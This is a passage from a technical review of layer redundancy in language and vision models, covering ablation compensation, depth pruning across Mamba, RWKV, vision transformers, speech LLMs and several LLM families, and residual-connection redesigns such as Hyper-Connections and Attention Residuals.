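The smallest model recovered slightly more than the whole loss, while the largest recovered only about a quarter of it. One reason is that the smallest model's suppressing heads had been reducing the correct name's lead by much more, so the model had more to gain when they suppressed it less. The other heads also compensated less in the larger models. In the 410M model, they offset about 80% of the loss left after suppression weakened, compared with about 9% in the 12B model. The trend also held in Meta's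 OPT models.

These results come from one narrow skill, but they are relevant to why large models tolerate the loss of layers. Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were more robust, and Llama-2-70B tolerated losing a larger share of its layers than smaller models in other families did. If compensation generally shrinks as models grow, something else must explain that tolerance, most likely that a deeper model divides the work into smaller steps, so each layer contributes a smaller share. A direct test would measure every layer's direct and total effects on the same text, in models of several sizes from one family.

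### What a single deletion can show

If deleting one part does a lot of harm, that is evidence that the model depended on the part during that test, although zeroing can exaggerate the harm. A small effect is harder to interpret. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a dormant backup head and an irrelevant head can look identical on every per-head measurement of the intact model, including the effect of deleting each one. Testing heads one at a time therefore cannot show that a head has no function.

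One run of the intact model gives the direct effect of every part. If a part has a large direct effect but little total effect, later parts are offsetting the loss, and comparing their outputs before and after the deletion shows which ones. Varying the deleted part's output in small steps then helps to show whether those later parts had been opposing it or are backups that switch on when it is lost. If both effects are small, the part may do little or may be a dormant backup. To find out which, the experimenter has to remove the parts it might be backing up and then remove it again.

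Incomplete repair is less of a problem when the only question is whether a head is one of those that carry out a task. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when repair hides some of their effect. Borderline parts are easier to misclassify, especially when the amount of repair differs between them.

Whatever causes compensation, it helps someone who wants a smaller model as long as the parts that provide it remain. The next deletion could remove those parts. In the toy model, the two duplicate heads both score zero before any deletion, so a method that scores every head once and deletes the lowest-scoring ones would remove both. A method that rescores after each deletion would remove one, find that the other now scores 2, and keep it.

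## Repeating the test on other architectures

Nearly every experiment so far deleted parts of transformers trained on text. Men and colleagues also removed layers from Mamba-2.8B and RWKV-7B, two language models without standard attention. Both kept working, which the researchers took as a sign that "the redundancy is universal across current LLMs", though RWKV seemed to them less redundant than the others.

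### Mamba and RWKV

A transformer looks back at every earlier token through attention. Mamba and RWKV instead carry a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, so their memory use does not grow with the text. Each Mamba layer spreads its input over several thousand channels and keeps 16 numbers for each. In simplified form, one channel computes

$$s_t = a_t \odot s_{t-1} + b_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t \cdot s_t$$

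Here $x_t$ is the channel's value at token $t$ and $s_t$ holds its 16 remembered numbers. The layer computes $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ from the current token, so what it keeps, adds and passes on depends on that token. It then adds its output to the residual stream, as a transformer's sublayers do, and skipping a layer works the same way as in a transformer.

Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers and RWKV-7B has 32. With a quarter of their layers removed, chosen by Block Influence, Mamba kept 90% of its average score on 13 tests and RWKV kept 73%. The Mamba figure is badly inflated because the intact model was already at chance on six of the tests, which supply 40% of its total score. The six are WSC, a two-option test, BoolQ, a yes/no test, and four exams with four options per question, including MMLU, on which it scored between 24.9% and 26.3%.

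HellaSwag, with four options, and PIQA, with two, are better tests because all the intact models did well on them. Retention in the table is the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the cut. The Llama-2-7B figures come from the same paper but are for a slightly larger cut.

| Model | Layers removed | Plain retention, 13 tests | HellaSwag (%) | Retained above chance | PIQA (%) | Retained above chance |
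|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 25% | 90% | 61.8 → 52.4 | 74% | 75.5 → 68.8 | 74% |
| RWKV-7B | 25% | 73% | 66.0 → 39.7 | 36% | 77.1 → 65.1 | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | 27% | 86% | 71.3 → 53.0 | 61% | 77.9 → 66.4 | 59% |

Mamba tolerated layer removal at least as well as Llama-2-7B. With 31% of its layers removed, it kept 60% of its margin on HellaSwag, about what Llama kept with 27% removed. Its score on XSum, a summarisation test, fell only from 15.0 to 14.0.

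RWKV tolerated layer removal much less well than Mamba. It lost almost two thirds of its margin on HellaSwag, and its score on a set of middle-school reading questions fell from 45.5% to 21.6%, below chance. Removing just three of its 32 layers hurt its HellaSwag performance about as much as removing 16 of 64 hurt Mamba's. These results fit the word "universal" if it means that some layers can be removed without a collapse, but not if it means that a quarter of them can be removed with little loss.

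### A second test on the same kinds of network

Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 on Mamba-2.8B and an older RWKV model, RWKV-4-World-7B. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and compared layers chosen by Block Influence with layers chosen by their own Shapley method.

| Model | Weights left | Perplexity, Block Influence | Perplexity, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.5 billion | 379 | 24.2 |
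| Mamba-2.8B | 2.3 billion | 4,074 | 31.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.0 billion | 98,716 | 41.2 |
| RWKV-4 7B | 6.2 billion | 38.7 | 34.2 |
| RWKV-4 7B | 5.6 billion | 90.0 | 56.3 |
| RWKV-4 7B | 4.9 billion | 252.5 | 131.0 |

Mamba's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so assigning every token the same probability would give a perplexity of about 50,000. The shortened Mamba had a worse perplexity, 98,716. A model that bad could not have scored 52% on HellaSwag or written usable summaries, so the two groups almost certainly deleted different layers, although both used Block Influence. This may be because Men and colleagues calibrated on whole old books and Ding and colleagues on ten short book excerpts. An implementation error in one study would also explain it.

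The Shapley columns support the earlier impression that RWKV tolerates less removal than Mamba. Between the first and last rows, each model's remaining weight count falls by about a fifth, while loss per token rises by 0.53 for Mamba and 1.34 for RWKV. The comparison omits the intact models, so the damage from the smallest cut is unknown.

Both studies tested redundancy in depth but not in width. Mamba has no attention heads, and the nearest equivalent to removing them would be to delete some of its channels, which neither study did. The RWKV version that Men and colleagues used divides its recurrent state into parts called heads, but they removed only whole layers. The claim that language models have more redundancy in depth than in width is therefore based only on transformers.

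### What the networks have in common

Mamba and RWKV replace attention but keep the residual stream. Men and colleagues point out that both also use pre-norm, which they argue mathematically causes redundancy. The two models therefore move information between tokens differently from Llama but share the part of its design most likely to make deletion harmless.

The best control is the image-classifier experiment by Veit and colleagues, in which deleting a single layer ruined only the network without residual connections. They explained this by comparing a residual network to a collection of many shallower networks. The output of the two-layer toy transformer was a sum of four terms, one for each choice of which layers to pass through. Each further module doubles the number of terms, so the 54-module image classifier has $2^{54}$ paths. Deleting one module removes only the half of these paths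 that run through it, whereas deleting any layer of a network without residual connections breaks its only path.

Real modules aren't linear, so the paths are not truly separate, but the idea has held up reasonably well. *On residual network depth* (2025) lists later attempts to give it a firmer mathematical basis, and describes a related finding that most of the gradient during training flows along the relatively short paths. It also cites an early result on image classifiers in which a much shallower and wider residual network beat a very deep and thin one. The explanation at the time was that extra layers brought diminishing benefits, which is much like today's complaint about language models.

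Layer redundancy may not be universal, mainly because every network in which researchers have so far found removable layers uses residual connections, which add the layers' outputs together. The one network that clearly failed the test did not use them. A language model without residual connections would be the decisive test, but such a model is hard to train at the depth of current models, which is why designers introduced the connections.

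### Transformers for images

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) removed layers and sublayers from several of these models, using the similarity score that He and colleagues had used on language models. They tested the pruned models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Guessing scores only 0.1%, so the share of original accuracy that a pruned model keeps needs almost no correction for chance.

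| Model | Layers | Accuracy intact | After removing whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5% | keeps 98.4% of its accuracy with 10 removed |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3% | loses 7 points with 1 removed; scores 3.3% with 4 removed |

Depth is the obvious difference, and it fits the finding that language models with more layers are more robust. But depth can't be the only cause, because models with the same architecture can also differ a lot in how much can be removed. DeiT-Base has the same design as ViT-Base, with 12 layers of the same size, but its developers trained it with a different recipe, and it tolerated roughly twice as many removals before it collapsed.

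Image models also differ from language models in which parts can be deleted with the least damage. In language models, attention sublayers are usually the safest to delete. The similarity score also selected attention first in DINOv2 and SwinV2, another vision transformer, but it selected feed-forward sublayers first in ViT and DeiT. Deleting ten whole layers from DINOv2 reduced its accuracy less than deleting ten attention sublayers, which left 83.7% of its accuracy, or ten feed-forward sublayers, which left 89.5%. Viespoli and Nanni call this counterintuitive. The two halves of a layer may partly cancel, as neighbouring layers do in several language models, so that removing both changes the residual stream less than removing one. The scores also select different positions in each case, so a fair test would delete both halves of the same ten layers, then each half alone.

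Retraining only the final classifier, for five passes over a new dataset, made every model more tolerant of sublayer removal. Across 12 datasets, DINOv2 kept a median of 98% of its accuracy after losing 40 of its 80 sublayers. DINOv3 did worst. Viespoli and Nanni suspect that it has little spare capacity because it was distilled from a much larger model, but their evidence comes from only one distilled model.

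### Language models that listen

Speech models often consist of an encoder that turns sound into vectors, a small projector network that converts the vectors into the format of a language model's embeddings, and an ordinary language model that writes the transcript. In *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs*, Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) built six such models on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models and asked whether the same layers can be removed for speech as for text.

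Using the angle method of Gromov and colleagues, researchers found nearly the same pattern of similar layers for spoken and written input, and deleting layers chosen from text alone worked as well on speech as deleting layers chosen from speech. The same layers could also be deleted for speech translation from French to English and from English to German. This is good evidence that the redundancy belongs to the language model and not to one kind of input, but it doesn't test a new architecture, since the deleted layers belong to Llama and Qwen.

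Without further training, removing layers often raised the word error rate by more than half. The researchers then fine-tuned the projector and the feed-forward sublayer just after the removed layers for 5,000 steps, and accepted a cut if the error rate rose by no more than 25% on any of three test sets. By that rule, Llama-3.1-8B could lose 14 of its 32 layers, Qwen2.5-7B 8 of 28, and Llama-3.2-1B only one of 16. Qwen's error rate on clean recordings rose from 2.01% to 2.36% when they fine-tuned both parts, and to 5.93% when they fine-tuned only the feed-forward sublayer.

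Speech transcription is an exception to the pattern in which layer removal harms text generation most, probably because it needs much less reasoning than solving a maths problem. Fine-tuning Qwen's attention weights on speech made its layers more alike but reduced the share that could be removed from 29% to 18%, which counts against similarity as a measure of redundancy.

### Differences between language-model families

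In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the layers of five language models, including the 2025 models Qwen3 and OLMo 3. They ran each model on web text and computed the cosine similarity between the residual streams entering every pair of layers. In Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Mistral-Nemo, similarity fell quickly as the distance between layers grew, so each layer resembled mainly its neighbours. In the Qwen3 models, distant layers also resembled each other.

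One method groups similar layers into clusters and deletes some from each cluster, which spreads the cuts more widely in Qwen3. To remove seven layers, it deleted layers 10 and 22 to 27 from Llama-3.1-8B, and layers 3, 11, 20 and 29 to 32 from Qwen3-8B. The pruned Qwen3-8B had an average perplexity of 28, compared with 263 using Block Influence.

The next table shows what happened when they removed 25 to 28% of each model's layers. The first column of figures gives the average similarity between layers, converted from their locality score. The last column subtracts chance, which averages about 36% over their nine tests.

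| Model | Average similarity between layers | Layers removed | Perplexity | Accuracy kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 9 of 32 | 8.5 → 151.9 | 50% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.52 | 9 of 32 | 14.3 → 40.7 | 73% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.53 | 11 of 40 | 13.9 → 50.9 | 57% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 9 of 36 | 13.7 → 151.6 | 51% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 11 of 40 | 12.1 → 37.4 | 48% |

The Qwen models had the most similar layers, but they did no better than the others on accuracy after layers were removed. OLMo 3 tolerated removal best, though its layers were only moderately similar. The results in the table support Yun and colleagues' warning that two layers with similar residual streams may still do different things.

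No model here keeps more than three quarters of its advantage over guessing, even though multiple-choice tests usually make shortened models look better than other tests do. Without correcting for guessing, Llama-3.1-8B keeps 77% of its score, while ShortGPT reported about 86% for Llama-2-7B after a similar cut. Newer models may have less spare capacity, which would fit the idea that longer training uses it up, but the studies differ in tests and methods, so I would not rely on the comparison.

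For both Llama and Qwen, the method picked the same layers whether it used 32 or 512 samples, and whether it calibrated on web pages or Wikipedia. This stability is consistent with redundancy being a fixed property of the model, but it doesn't show that the method chose the best layers to remove. When the researchers instead chose Llama's seven layers by measured perplexity, perplexity fell from 42.0 to 18.6, but accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.4%. Yun and colleagues list normalisation, the ratio of depth to width and the training recipe as possible causes of the differences between model families, and say that only controlled training runs could separate their effects.

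None of these comparisons includes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward sublayer consists of many smaller networks and each token passes through only a few. Deleting a layer from such a model removes many of these networks, so the results above may not apply to it.

### Can training prevent it?

If redundancy comes from the design, a different design might remove it. Researchers call this redundancy the curse of depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so a late layer has to produce a larger output to change the stream as much as an early one did. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compares trained models with a null baseline and concludes that the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than from training.

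There is evidence that layer redundancy increases with depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm models trained with 12 to 32 layers but otherwise identical, and found that the layers of deeper models had less effect and were easier to swap. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) gives a possible reason. It finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, and attributes this to similar layers averaging out each other's errors instead of building on each other. On that account, a layer in a 32-layer model does something useful, but any other layer could do nearly the same thing.

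The best-known remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of layer $l$ by the square root of its position:

$$X_l = X_{l-1} + G_l\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(X_{l-1})\right)$$

where $G_l$ stands for the layer's computation. This stops the stream from growing so fast. Whether it makes late layers matter more is doubtful, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take again the 32-layer model whose embedding and updates all have length 1 and are at right angles. Without scaling, the update of layer 32 is 18% as long as the stream it meets. If scaling shrinks each update in proportion, the update has length 0.18 and the stream 2.2, which is 8%. Late layers start out weaker, and training has to make up the difference.

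The experiments are consistent with the arithmetic. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not discernibly improve three measures of how much a model uses its late layers, and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier layers. Adding layers part-way through training did help, giving higher depth scores, the measure Csordás and colleagues introduced, in all but one comparison. Srivastava and Kanan trained models of up to 512 layers and found that LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm stopped improving after 256. Their own method, which enlarges the residual stream instead of damping it, had the lowest loss at every depth.

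### New ways to connect layers

Other researchers have changed the residual connection itself. Hyper-Connections keep several parallel copies of the stream and mix them. Attention Residuals drop the running sum. As *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) sets out, each sublayer takes as input a weighted average of the embedding $v_0$ and all earlier sublayer outputs $v_1, \dots, v_{l-1}$:

$$h_l = \sum_{r=0}^{l-1} \pi_{r\to l}\, v_r, \qquad \pi_{r \to l} = \frac{\exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_r))}{\sum_{u}\exp(q_l \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(v_u))}$$

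Each sublayer has its own learned vector $q_l$. There is no residual stream to carry the input past a deleted sublayer unchanged, so deleting a sublayer means removing its output from every later average. An experimenter can set that output to zero or drop it from the softmax. The two methods give the same predictions because the inputs they produce for each later sublayer differ only by a common factor, which normalisation cancels.

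Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs from scratch for *DepthBench*, each with about 400 million weights, on 8 billion tokens and in shapes from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones. The table shows three of the designs. Its last two columns cover pairs of layers in the last three quarters of the 32-layer models. The first of these columns gives the share of pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changed the later layer's update by more than 45%. The second gives the share in which swapping the two layers changed the loss by more than 15%.

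| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Strong effect of skipping | Strong effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

At a fixed number of weights, ordinary pre-norm models got worse as they got deeper and narrower, and most changes to normalisation, including LayerNorm Scaling, did not help much. The two designs with new connections kept improving up to 70 layers. Their late layers also depended on each other far more than those in ordinary models, so weak dependence between late layers is not inevitable.

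Then Wang and colleagues deleted single layers and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. In the Attention Residuals model, deletions hurt accuracy across a wider range of layers, and the first and last layers mattered a lot. The Hyper-Connections model behaved like the pre-norm one: deleting the first layer reduced accuracy sharply, while deleting most later layers reduced it modestly. Although the Hyper-Connections model made better use of depth, its layers were no harder to remove, so a small loss from deleting one layer is poor evidence that a model wastes depth.

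The versions in the largest models are less impressive than the originals. DeepSeek-V4 uses a constrained form of Hyper-Connections, and Kimi K3 applies Attention Residuals between blocks of layers to save memory. In DepthBench, neither form kept improving with depth. With the constrained Hyper-Connections, the four copies of the stream became nearly alike. In the block version of Attention Residuals, layers in the first block put almost no weight on each other's output, so the first eight layers of a 32-layer model worked in parallel from the embedding. The models tested were small, and at 1.6 billion weights only the full Attention Residuals design still gained clearly from depth. Depth also slows models down, since going from 16 to 70 layers more than doubled the cache of keys and values.

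In *DeepCrossAttention*, Heddes, Fu and colleagues (2025) at Google describe a related design in which every layer builds its queries, keys and values from three separate weighted combinations of all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the input. In a small motivating test, ten linear layers of rank 3 with ordinary residual connections could not learn to return their 100-number input after 1,000 training batches, while the same layers with learned weights came very close. On a benchmark of news text, a 30-layer model with the new connections had a lower perplexity than an ordinary 42-layer transformer. A Google Research post from November 2026, *Supercharging transformer residual connections*, presents the same work and the claim that models reach equal quality up to three times faster.

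Heddes and colleagues' main experiments include no layer deletions. Their 30-layer model beat an ordinary 42-layer one, which suggests that the ordinary model used its extra layers badly, but the Hyper-Connections result is a reason not to guess what deletion would do. The learned weights favoured the embedding and the few most recent layers, so a reasonable prediction is that removing a layer would do the most damage to the layers immediately after it. Wang and colleagues have released their trained models across all the shapes, so the equivalent test on the other designs would take little compute. The test would be to remove a quarter of the layers from each model, chosen by measured loss, and compare the damage at equal depth.
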